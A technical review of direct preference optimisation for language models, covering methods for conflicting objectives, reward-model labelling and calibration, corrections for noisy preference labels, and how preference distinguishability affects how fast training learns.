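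The experiments used three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets with two, four and five objectives, collecting 300 labels in each of six rounds. Excluding conflicting pairs and labelling the same number of other pairs instead lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The drop was largest for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and small on the other two datasets. When the method was allowed to select conflicting pairs, they made up 50–60% of its selections on PKU-SafeRLHF and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

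The theoretical argument for keeping these pairs is weaker than the experimental evidence. If one objective's $p_k$ is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$ and another's is at most $\tfrac12-\delta$, the model's $q$ must differ from one of them by at least $\delta$, so at least one objective always has a nonzero gradient on the pair. But this is also true when the model has already reached the ideal compromise. The objectives' gradients then cancel, and the model learns nothing more about that pair from additional labels.

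The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, the conflicting pairs had only helpfulness labels, so no label counteracted the push towards unsafe answers. Vu and colleagues obtained labels for every objective and combined the gradients. That difference can't explain why RCS also beat pairs chosen by average score, since that baseline took harmlessness into account. The number of candidates may matter there, because ten responses give 45 possible pairs, so RCS can usually find an agreeing pair for the same prompt, whereas Vu and colleagues had three pairs per prompt. Replacing conflicting pairs looks sensible for a developer who wants one safe, helpful model and can easily sample many responses, but it's a poor basis for a range of models with different trade-offs.

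### Combining the gradients

A developer who keeps the conflicting pairs can compute a DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ and gradient $g_i$ for each objective, then decide at every step how to combine the gradients. This needs labels for every objective but no reward models. Loss weighting, the simplest version, adds the gradients with fixed weights. One large gradient can dominate the sum, so a step may make another objective worse even when a different step would have improved both.

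The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for such a step. It chooses coefficients $c_i\ge 0$ that sum to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,g_i\Big\|$$

If the shortest vector isn't zero, a small step against it reduces every loss. If it is zero, no direction improves every loss at once, and the model is at a Pareto-critical point. This is always the case for a single conflicting pair, because coefficients of $q$ and $1-q$ make its two gradients cancel at any margin. MGDA can therefore make progress only when a batch also has other pairs.

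MGDA tends to give most weight to the objective with the smallest gradient, which may be the one the model has nearly finished learning. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each gradient by its loss before choosing the coefficients, then applies them to the original gradients. The ratio of loss to gradient length roughly estimates how far an objective is from its optimum, so this favours objectives that are further from their optimum. On a toy problem with two objectives that share an optimum, MGDA-Decoupled converged in 265 steps and equal weighting in 1,201, while standard MGDA stalled.

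The paper describes the result as a shared descent direction, but this is not guaranteed when the step uses the original gradients. Suppose the two divided gradients are equally long and point in nearly opposite directions, so each gets a coefficient of one half. If the first loss is four times the second, the first original gradient is four times as long as the second, and the combined step makes the second objective worse.

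In DPO the difference may be small, because every loss starts at 0.693, which makes the initial coefficients the same as in standard MGDA. The language-model experiments didn't include standard MGDA, so they can't show whether dividing by the loss helped.

Those experiments used UltraFeedback's four objectives. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best-rated response in the dataset, and the net win rate is wins minus losses. MGDA-Decoupled raised this rate by 2.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, the only significant improvement among the methods tested, and by 4.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B. A version that scales all gradients to the same length gained 4.1 points on Qwen. Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback's objectives often agree, which leaves few conflicts for such a method to resolve. MGDA-Decoupled also doesn't let users weight the objectives, because the geometry of the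 gradients determines the single compromise it produces.

RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, takes a preference vector of user weights $w_i$, one for each objective. It starts from the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$ and adds a correction of length $c\|g_0\|$, with $c$ below 1, in a direction that helps the objective that $g_0$ alone would serve worst. The correction is a mixture of the objectives' gradients. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the uncapped correction often consisted mostly of the second objective's gradient, which pulled training away from what the user wanted. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at its user weight.

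One test used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Human labels determined which summary won on quality, and the shorter one won on conciseness. The two labels conflicted in 60% of pairs. At unequal weights, loss weighting generally improved the favoured objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO's Pareto front was also further out than those of loss weighting and AMoPO. The test measured how well the models ranked held-out pairs, not the summaries they generated.

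The safety results were more mixed. On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the same two baselines for four models. At equal weights, RACO's win rates ranged from 47% to 71%, and three of the eight were below 50%. The judge's instructions put harmlessness first, which probably lowered RACO's win rates, since its gains were often in helpfulness.

### AMoPO: no reward model and no reference model

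Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, remove the reference model as well. They use SimPO's implicit reward and calculate it once per objective with a different prompt. Each prompt $x_k$ names one objective and includes a score for it. With $m_k$ as the resulting margin, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_k \alpha_k\log\sigma(m_k)$$

AMoPO computes the weights $\alpha_k$ from the model's token probabilities instead of taking them from a user. For each objective, it takes the mean and variance of these probabilities and draws a number from a normal distribution with those values. It then rescales the draws so that they are positive and sum to one. This is meant to give more weight to objectives on which the model is confident. However, the responses are the same under every prompt, so the mean probabilities are probably close and much of the variation in the weights is likely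 to be sampling noise.

AMoPO avoids training a reward model but still needs scores for each objective. HelpSteer2 supplies them for helpfulness and correctness, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to add scores for instruction-following. More importantly, the loss treats the same response as chosen under every prompt. If that response is more helpful but less correct, every term still favours it, so the loss doesn't represent the disagreement between the objectives.

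On AlpacaEval 2, AMoPO's raw win rate with Qwen2.5 14B was 63.9%, compared with 58.6% for SimPO and 55.7% for MODPO. With the 7B model, the three scores were 58.5%, 56.1% and 52.8%. Fixed equal weights produced most of this gain without sampling, scoring 63.6% at 14B and 57.6% at 7B. Sampling the weights helped more at 32B, where it raised the score from 65.3% to 69.3%. These benchmarks measure general answer quality, so the results support using prompts for separate objectives as a training technique. The benchmarks don't measure trade-offs between objectives, for which RACO's comparison is more relevant.

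### One model for every preference vector

All the methods above produce a model with one fixed trade-off. A preference-conditioned policy instead takes the objectives' weights as part of its input, so a user can change them without more training.

MO-ODPO, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, uses DPO to train a model to follow objective weights given in its prompt. It draws the weights at random, writes them into the prompt, samples two responses and labels the one with the higher weighted reward as chosen. The weights affect the label but not the target margin, and the size of the gap in weighted reward has no effect. When each response is better on a different objective, the pair can get opposite labels under different weights, which teaches the model to respond to them. If the model's responses to a prompt hardly differ in harmlessness or helpfulness, they teach it little about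 how to use the weights.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, could not get MO-ODPO to produce a wide front on Llama 2 7B, although the original MO-ODPO paper reports one with a larger model and longer training. Their method, MAESTRO, uses the same kind of prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", but trains with PPO on the weighted reward. It needs only one run for all preference vectors, but it requires reinforcement learning and a reward model for every objective.

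MAESTRO's main contribution is how it chooses which preference vectors to train on. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution, but the best distribution varied by task. Concentrating on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness, where more extreme weights worked better. MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training, shifting it towards the preference vectors for which the model's weighted reward is currently lowest.

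A low reward doesn't always mean poor training, though. When objectives conflict, even an ideal model gets a lower reward at balanced weights than at extreme ones, because it can't do well on every objective at once. MAESTRO may therefore train on balanced weights more than necessary. The shortfall from the best achievable reward would be a better measure, but calculating it would require the separate training runs that the method avoids.

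On BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, MAESTRO's lowest weighted reward over the tested preference vectors was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best baseline in that comparison. Multi-objective RLHF with a separate run for each of eleven preference vectors took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO took 9, about as many as one of those runs, because it shares a single model across the vectors. Its Pareto front was as good as or better than the one from the separate runs.

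The model's use of weights also generalised across objectives. After training on one pair, it responded to weights on the other pair over a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did. The method helped less on summarisation, because the two reward models' scores were almost independent and there was little trade-off to learn.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

Vári-Kakas and colleagues criticise fixed weights because they can't reach balanced solutions where the Pareto front curves inwards. This is a standard result in multi-objective optimisation, but *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* explains that it doesn't apply to average rewards when policies may be random. Choosing at random between two policies gives average rewards on the straight line between theirs, so the front can't curve inwards.

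Suppose a developer has two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and answers each request with the first with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise with the second. If $J_i$ is the expected reward on objective $i$, then

$$J_i(\lambda\pi_1+(1-\lambda)\pi_2)=\lambda J_i(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_i(\pi_2)$$

Every point on the straight line between two attainable results is therefore also attainable, so the set of attainable results is convex and its front never curves inward. At any point on the front, a straight line (or a plane, with more objectives) touches the set and has the rest of the set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point is optimal. The argument still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty for a mixture is never more than the average of the two policies' penalties.

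Weighted sums can still be awkward to use. In the earlier example, three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that assigns them equal probability. The ideal model's average scores are as follows.

| Weights | Average on objective 1 | Average on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
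| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Most of the front lies between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so a developer who tried only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would see little of it. Lee and colleagues mention a 1997 result that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points on the front. An apparent gap may just mean that the developer tried too few weights.

The criticism applies more strongly to real networks, which can't represent every policy. Averaging the parameters of two models doesn't give a mixture of their answers, so a small network's front can curve inward in places that no weighted sum reaches. The developer could still get the average rewards of a mixture by choosing between the two models at random, but would have to store both.

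Combining gradients may not solve this problem either. MGDA can stop inside a dent, but the user can't choose where it stops. By RACO's convergence theorem, any point where training settles is also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, so its better fronts must come from the route training takes or where it stops, not from a kind of solution that weighted losses rule out. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared their method only with equal weights, so their experiments can't show that other weights would have failed.

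Weighted sums fail when the user's goal applies to each answer separately. Someone who judges an answer by its worse score would always choose the (0.4, 0.4) answer, which no preference vector selects. Alternating between the two extreme answers doesn't help, because each scores zero on one of the objectives. To fix this, a developer can score each response by the lower of its two rewards, label pairs by that score and run ordinary DPO.

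## Reward models as labellers

A reward model can label which response in a DPO preference pair is chosen and measure how much better it is than the rejected one. Plain DPO uses only the label, while ODPO, MMPO and MODPO also use the size of the gap, so the scores must be accurate in scale as well as in order.

### From samples to pairs

The usual pipeline, as in Meng and colleagues' recipe, samples several responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Many developers then repeat the process with the newly trained model. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, point out that this way of building pairs is expensive when people do the scoring, because someone has to read every response to produce a single pair. A reward model can score the extra responses at little cost.

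Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one makes the preference label more reliable but exaggerates the difference in quality. Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error of the same size. Among five responses, the highest score exceeds the lowest by 3.3 points on average. Part of this gap comes from scoring error, because a response with a large positive error is more likely to score highest. The average true difference is half as large, about 1.6. For two responses picked at random, the average gap in scores is 1.6, and the higher-scoring response is truly better by 0.8 on average.

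In this example, labels are right 95% of the time when the measured gap is 3.3, 79% when it is 1.6, and 52% when it is 0.1. So best-against-worst pairing works well for labelling, but a developer who copies the measured gap into the target margin will set a margin about twice as large as the difference in quality justifies. A later section discusses whether best-against-worst pairing also gives the most useful training pairs.

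### Why labels are least reliable at small margins

A reward model reverses a label when its error favours the worse response by more than the true gap between the two responses. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token to the score a response deserves. If the worse response is 100 tokens longer, it gains one point on the better one. This bias reverses the label if the true gap is 0.5 points, but not if it is 3 points.

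A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs with explicit margin $\delta$, raters prefer the higher-scoring response with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. This is the probability the Bradley-Terry model would predict if the scores were the true rewards.

| Explicit margin | Chance that a rater agrees with the label | Disagreements per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 475 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 269 |
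| 3 | 95.3% | 47 |

At a margin of 0.1, the label is barely better than a coin toss.

These disagreements include both scoring mistakes and real differences in taste, as with the two essays on closing a town centre to cars. The probability alone isn't enough to distinguish mistakes from differences in taste.

Labelling with a reward model also removes the disagreement that human labels preserve. At a margin of 0.1, the 475 dissenting votes among 1,000 human labels would keep the implicit margin close to zero, but even a calibrated reward model labels all 1,000 pairs in the same direction. A developer can avoid this by drawing each label at random with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, or by training on the probability itself, as MMPO does.

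There is some evidence that real models are roughly calibrated. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, in which the accuracy of preference models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters roughly followed the logistic curve. Yang and colleagues' own measurements show the same upward trend, although they used a DPO model's implicit margins and checked them against PairRM instead of people. The two models agreed on 54–55% of the pairs with the smallest margins and 61–63% of those with the largest. A calibrated model would reach these rates at margins of about 0.2 and 0.5, so even the group with the largest margins contained many pairs that were hard to rank.

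### Shifting and rescaling the scores

As in the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to every score changes neither the labels nor the explicit margins. Multiplying every score by 10 also leaves the labels unchanged, but it makes every explicit margin ten times as large. This doesn't affect plain DPO, which uses only the labels, but it can greatly change training for methods that use the margins.

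*reward-lens* measured a hundredfold difference between two reward models, which shows how large this effect could be in practice. The table shows what a typical gap from each model would do as a target margin, using 0.05 for ArmoRM and 5 for the Skywork model.

| Method | Target at a gap of 0.05 | Starting weight | Target at a gap of 5 | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference as target | 0.05 | 0.51 | 5 | 0.99 |
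| ODPO's logarithmic offset | −3.0 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.83 |

When the target is the raw score difference, ArmoRM's targets are so small that the method is nearly plain DPO. With ODPO's logarithm, multiplying the scores by $c$ adds $\log c$ to every target (at $\alpha=1$), so switching to a scorer whose scores are 100 times larger adds a constant margin of about 4.6. In MODPO, rescaling an auxiliary reward changes its effective weight, even though the weights the user chose stay the same.

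The remedy is cheap if some human comparisons are available. Let $\delta_i$ be the score of the response that a person preferred minus the score of the other one, so that it is negative when the scorer disagrees. The developer picks the single number $k$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i\log\sigma(k\,\delta_i)$$

and multiplies all the scores by it. If raters agree with the scorer on 62% of pairs with a gap of 1, for example, $k$ should be about 0.5. Without human labels, dividing each scorer's gaps by their standard deviation makes two scorers comparable but doesn't calibrate either of them. A single $k$ also can't repair a scorer that exaggerates gaps on mathematics and understates them on poetry, or one that rewards length.

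### How many labels are wrong?

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) scored five public DPO datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), the chosen response had the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because its rejected responses are working programs with bugs deliberately inserted.

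FsfairX makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20–30% of the labels does not mean that 20–30% of them are wrong. If the dataset's labels are wrong at rate $a$, and the reward model is independently wrong at rate $b$, the two agree on a share $1-a-b+2ab$ of pairs. Agreement of 75% could mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong and the reward model is perfect, that the labels are perfect and the reward model is wrong a quarter of the time, or that the error rates are about 14% and 15%. The errors probably aren't independent either, since FsfairX trained partly on UltraFeedback and may have learned some of its errors, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

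Some of the mismatch comes from turning ratings into pairs. For HelpSteer2, Djuhera and colleagues preferred the response with the higher mean rating across attributes that include complexity and verbosity, so a response can be preferred for being long-winded. Some UltraFeedback pairs have equal scores, which makes the choice arbitrary. The gaps between FsfairX's scores for HelpSteer2 pairs also cluster near zero, where even good scorers often disagree.

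The more useful test is whether removing the disputed pairs improves training. Djuhera and colleagues tried this on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels. One filter kept the pairs in which FsfairX scored the chosen response higher, and another kept only those with a gap above the 60th percentile. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. (The averages come from the paper's two leaderboard scores, because its own printed averages don't match them.)

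| HelpSteer3 pairs used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.3 | 56.6 |
| Chosen response scores higher | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| Gap above the 60th percentile | 50.5 | 56.0 |

The differences are small but go in the same direction for both models. Djuhera and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of a pair matters more than the size of its gap. That seems right but incomplete, because the gap filter also discarded 60% of the data. If the filter used signed gaps, the pairs it kept were almost certainly in the right order too, so wrong labels can't explain why it did worse.

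The order filter isn't enough by itself. When Djuhera and colleagues used only this filter to build a mixture of all five datasets, Llama scored 13.8% on the MATH benchmark, against 22.7% after training on the unfiltered TuluDPO. Adding filters for prompt quality and task balance produced their final dataset, UltraMix, which averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. The same recipe without the reward filter scored 52.9. Checking labels against a reward model therefore seems worthwhile, as long as the check doesn't distort the mix of tasks. Part of the gain may come from the minimum score that UltraMix also sets for chosen responses.

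Djuhera and colleagues repeated the scoring for TuluDPO and ORPO with a Skywork reward model. They found that the gaps had a similar distribution but extended further in both directions, and took this as a sign of higher variance and a reason to prefer FsfairX. A difference in scale would have the same effect. Doubling every FsfairX score would also widen the gaps in both directions, without making any label less reliable.

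Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained very different estimates in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* when they ran Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels look wrong, on five datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
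| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

For UltraFeedback, 6% is far below the 20–30% disagreement in the audit, but the two figures probably measure different things. The paper studies reward models that learn a rating for each response separately. It lists 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, which is exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. Both facts suggest that Cleanlab judged single responses. Two responses rated 4 and 5 can both have sensible ratings even if their order is wrong, so a dataset can have few bad ratings and many doubtful pairs.

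In a dataset of comparisons, if both responses in a pair are good, the rejected one may look mislabelled as bad even though the rater ordered the pair correctly. The figures for HH-RLHF and SHP are therefore poor estimates of how many pairs have the wrong winner. If nearly half of SHP's pairs were reversed, the data would contain almost no signal, and MMPO could hardly have improved a model with it.

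### What a rubric does to the gap

The size of a gap also depends on what the judge scores. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, CAPS, that starts from an explicit criterion such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter, and several models produce 20 responses to each. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scores every response from 1 to 10, both as a rubric judge, which is given the criterion and scores how well the response meets it, and as a blind judge, which scores overall quality without the criterion. For each response, CAPS takes the median of three scores from each judge.

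One medical prompt asks which drug is safe for a patient worried about muscle damage, and the criterion requires the answer to name omega-3 fatty acids. One response does, and another fluently but wrongly recommends fenofibrate. The blind judge, which did not see the criterion, scored them 8 and 6, a gap of 2, while the rubric judge scored them 9 and 1, a gap of 8.

Across 6,158 pairs on Chinese law, the rubric judge's gaps were 1.25 points larger than the blind judge's, but the selection rules guarantee some of this difference. By default, the chosen response needs a rubric score above 7 and the rejected one a score below 7. These median scores are whole numbers, so the rubric gap is at least 2. CAPS accepts blind gaps from 1 to 5, and its ranking favours pairs whose rubric gap is at least as large as the blind gap. The 1.25-point difference therefore applies to the selected pairs and can't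 be used to estimate how much a rubric widens gaps in general.

Better evidence comes from training Qwen3 8B on pairs selected in different ways. The first column of results is for IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the second is for a legal practice benchmark.

| Selection of pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
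| Blind judge only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Rubric judge only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| Both judges (CAPS) | 35.0 | 47.9 |

The rubric helped more in law, where two fluent answers can rest on different statutes and a general judge may fail to identify which one applies. Using both judges worked best on both tests, although each figure comes from a single training run. It also takes many judge calls, with the medical version needing 5.4 million to produce about 2,000 pairs.

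Changing the judge's prompt can change the gap between two answers as much as changing the reward model, which matters to a developer who sets target margins. A rubric gap of 8 and a blind gap of 2 for the same two answers are both reasonable, but they measure different qualities, and no single scale factor converts one into the other.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Some methods leave the doubtful pairs in the dataset and change the loss instead. Suppose that, without labelling errors, the first response in a pair would win with probability $\eta=\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the true reward difference. Errors then flip each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The first response now wins with probability

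$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta+\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

and the average DPO loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ instead of at $d$. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive this shift in a more general form, in which the flip rate can vary between pairs and depend on which response is better. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, random flips shrink the implicit margin but don't reverse it.

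Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses label smoothing. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and trains on both possibilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

For a pair with one label, the loss is lowest at a margin of $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 at $\varepsilon=0.2$. The pair's gradient is zero at that margin, whereas in plain DPO it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin.

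Robust DPO (rDPO) tries to undo the flips. It needs a loss that equals the clean loss once it is averaged over the possible flips. Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss and $\tilde\ell(m)$ for the corrected one. The requirement is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-m)=\ell(m)$$

The same equation must hold with $-m$ in place of $m$. Solving the two together gives

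$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss differs from cDPO's only in the sign of the second term and the division by $1-2\varepsilon$, but the two methods have nearly opposite effects. The table shows the best implicit margin for each method when 20% of labels are flipped at random and the method is given this rate.

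| True reward difference | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 3 |

With many votes per pair, cDPO makes the shrinkage worse, because it in effect applies the noise a second time. It is best understood as a brake on overconfidence. rDPO recovers the true differences, but only on average over many labels. For a single pair, the strength of its push towards the recorded label is

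$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.2$, this weight starts at 0.83 and never falls below 0.33, however large $m$ becomes. Opposite labels on similar pairs are therefore needed to stop the margin from growing, and a dataset with one label per pair may have too few of them. rDPO also becomes unstable as the flip rate nears one half. If the flip rate were 47.8%, the share of SHP that Cleanlab flagged, the loss would be divided by 0.045, multiplying every gradient by about 22.

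### Why one flip rate fits badly

Both corrections usually use a single error rate $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset. This suits errors that don't depend on the responses, such as those from a worker clicking at random. A reward model's errors cluster at small margins, so a single $\varepsilon$ is too low for close pairs and too high for clear ones.

Suppose half the pairs have a true difference of 0.5 and a flip rate of 40%, and the other half have a true difference of 3 and a flip rate of 5%. With the average flip rate of 22.5%, cDPO gives every singly labelled pair the same stopping point, 1.24, which is too high for the close pairs and too low for the clear ones. With the same rate, rDPO would settle at 0.18 for the close pairs instead of 0.5. It has no minimum for the clear pairs, because the assumed rate is higher than their share of wrong labels and the loss corrects for errors that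 aren't there.

The obvious fix is to make the flip rate fall as the explicit margin grows. Setting $\varepsilon=\sigma(-k\delta)$ for each pair turns the cDPO loss into the MMPO loss from earlier, with its minimum at $m=k\delta$. MMPO is therefore label smoothing with a separate flip rate for each pair, and depends on $k$ being right.

Experiments that flip labels at random can hide this weakness, because they make every label equally likely to be wrong, which is the assumption behind using a single rate. When Sun and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random, ordinary smoothing did as well as their more elaborate γ-PO. The result might have been different if the errors had come from a reward model.

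### Learning a weight for each pair

Newer methods try to learn which labels to trust. Qu and colleagues start by giving labels that favour the first response a weight of $g^+$ and labels that favour the second a weight of $g^-$. The best implicit margin then becomes

$$m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

so the right ratio of weights cancels the effect of the noise. With 20% random flips and a true difference of 3, labels for the better response need 5.9 times the weight of labels for the worse one. With a true difference of 0.1 the ratio is only 1.04. This makes sense, because a label that contradicts a clear difference is probably an error, while a label on a near-tie tells us little whichever way it goes.

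The true difference is unknown in practice, so the PACMR-DPO method trains a small network to set the weights from the pair's current implicit margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards. Training works on two levels. The language model learns from the weighted pairs, and the weighting network learns to make the language model's preferences consistent. To measure consistency, the method translates a prompt from English to Chinese and back, leaves the responses unchanged, and compares the model's preferences before and after.

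The translation test removes the need for the small set of clean labels that earlier methods of this type usually required. Qu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data with randomly flipped labels, and found larger gains over the DPO baselines at medium and high noise rates. But their proof that two-level training recovers the clean optimum assumes clean labels at the upper level. Consistency is a weaker signal than clean labels, because a model that always favours the longer response would pass the translation test perfectly.

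Other methods use different signs to detect bad labels. ROPO weakens the gradients of uncertain pairs and alternates training with filtering. PerpCorrect uses the difference between the two responses' perplexity under a language model to find and correct reversed labels. Like γ-PO, methods that rely on the model being trained have difficulty distinguishing unlearned pairs from mislabelled ones. A separate reward model avoids this problem but introduces its own errors.

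It may be better to clean the reward model's training data before the model labels anything. Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM for this purpose. It compares each response's rating with the reward model's predictions for responses that are close to it in a language model's internal representation. It then removes ratings that fit poorly with those predictions from training, up to a share that the developer sets. In tests with deliberately flipped labels, the mean squared error on HelpSteer fell from 0.083 to 0.063. Using the cleaner reward model for reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.727 to 0.745.

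SelectiveRM assumes that similar responses deserve similar ratings. This is often true, but not for the addition problem whose two answers differ in one digit, or for the coding task in which `max(0, max(xs))` is nearly right. SelectiveRM could treat a correct low rating for the wrong answer as noise, because the most similar responses are correct and have high ratings.

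## Distinguishability and the speed of learning

The way a language model represents its inputs also affects how quickly DPO learns from correct labels. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) used DPO to teach a model personality traits and opinions. With the same settings and number of examples, the loss fell quickly for some traits and slowly for others. They attribute the difference to preference distinguishability, which is how far apart the model represents preferred and non-preferred examples.

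### A distance between groups of examples

Each prompt is the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" followed by a statement. In the data for agreeableness, the chosen response is "Yes" if the statement is about treating people kindly and "No" if it is about enjoying arguments. Statements that fit the trait are called preferred examples, and the others are called non-preferred examples.

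Before answering, the model converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, written $g(x)$. In Llama-2-7B the list has 4,096 entries. Let $\mu_+$ be the average hidden state of the preferred examples and $\mu_-$ that of the non-preferred ones. Distinguishability is the distance between them:

$$D=\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|$$

When Im and Li plotted the hidden states, the statements for and against agreeableness formed more clearly separate groups than those for and against total utilitarianism.

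An explicit margin is defined for a single pair, whereas $D$ describes all the examples of a trait together. Explicit margins can't explain why some traits take longer to learn, because a right-or-wrong checker would assign every pair here a margin of 1. The wording of the responses can't explain it either, because the responses are always "Yes" and "No". The traits differ in how differently the model represents prompts that call for "Yes" and prompts that call for "No". *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the similar term "pairwise distinguishability" for the absolute difference between a judge's scores for two responses, which is the size of the explicit margin.

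### Training only the output layer

For the theory, Im and Li train only the output layer, a matrix with one row of weights for each token. The dot product of a row with $g(x)$ gives that token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for "Yes" and "No", so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, and the log of the ratio is the difference between their logits. The gradient changes the two rows by equal and opposite amounts. If $u$ is the change in the "Yes" row since training began, the implicit margin is $2\beta\,u\cdot g(x)$ for a preferred example and $-2\beta\,u\cdot g(x)$ for a non-preferred one.

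DPO here amounts to logistic regression, a standard way to separate two groups with a flat boundary. Every example starts with the usual weight of one half, so with learning rate $\eta$ and equal numbers of examples on each side, the first step is

$$u=\frac{\eta\beta}{4}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

where the averages are those of the training examples. This raises the average implicit margin by $\eta\beta^2D^2/4$. The distance counts twice, because a more distinct trait produces a longer step and a step of any given length also separates its statements more. Doubling $D$ therefore quadruples the first gain.

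### An upper limit and a guaranteed minimum

Theorem 4.1 extends this to $t$ steps. Im and Li write the distance as $D=d^{\Delta}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, and set $\beta=\beta'/\sqrt d$. If the hidden states are neither too large nor too spread out, and the learning rate is small enough, then with high probability the output matrix $W$ satisfies

$$\|W(t)-W(0)\|\;\le\;6\beta'\eta\,t\,d^{\Delta-1/2}\;=\;6\beta\eta\,t\,D$$

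A short argument shows why. The loss is convex in the output weights, and on a convex function gradient descent with small steps never takes a longer step than its first. That first step is proportional to the distance between the two averages, so $t$ steps can't move the weights further than $t$ times as far. (Im and Li use an induction instead, but the sum in it grows with $t$, so their final inequality doesn't follow from it.)

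Im and Li conclude that higher distinguishability leads to faster learning, but Theorem 4.1 only partly supports this. The theorem gives an upper bound, so it limits how fast the weights can change for an indistinct trait but doesn't guarantee that they change quickly for a distinct one.

Theorem 4.2 supplies the other half under stricter conditions. It measures the cosine similarity between the model's decision boundary, which is the "Yes" row minus the "No" row, and the direction $\mu_+-\mu_-$, which is close to the best boundary. If the similarity starts at $\phi$, then after $t$ steps it is at least

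$$\phi+\frac{(1-13d^{-v}-\phi)\,\beta\eta\,t\,D}{8\|W_B\|+\frac{1}{24\beta'c_n'}}$$

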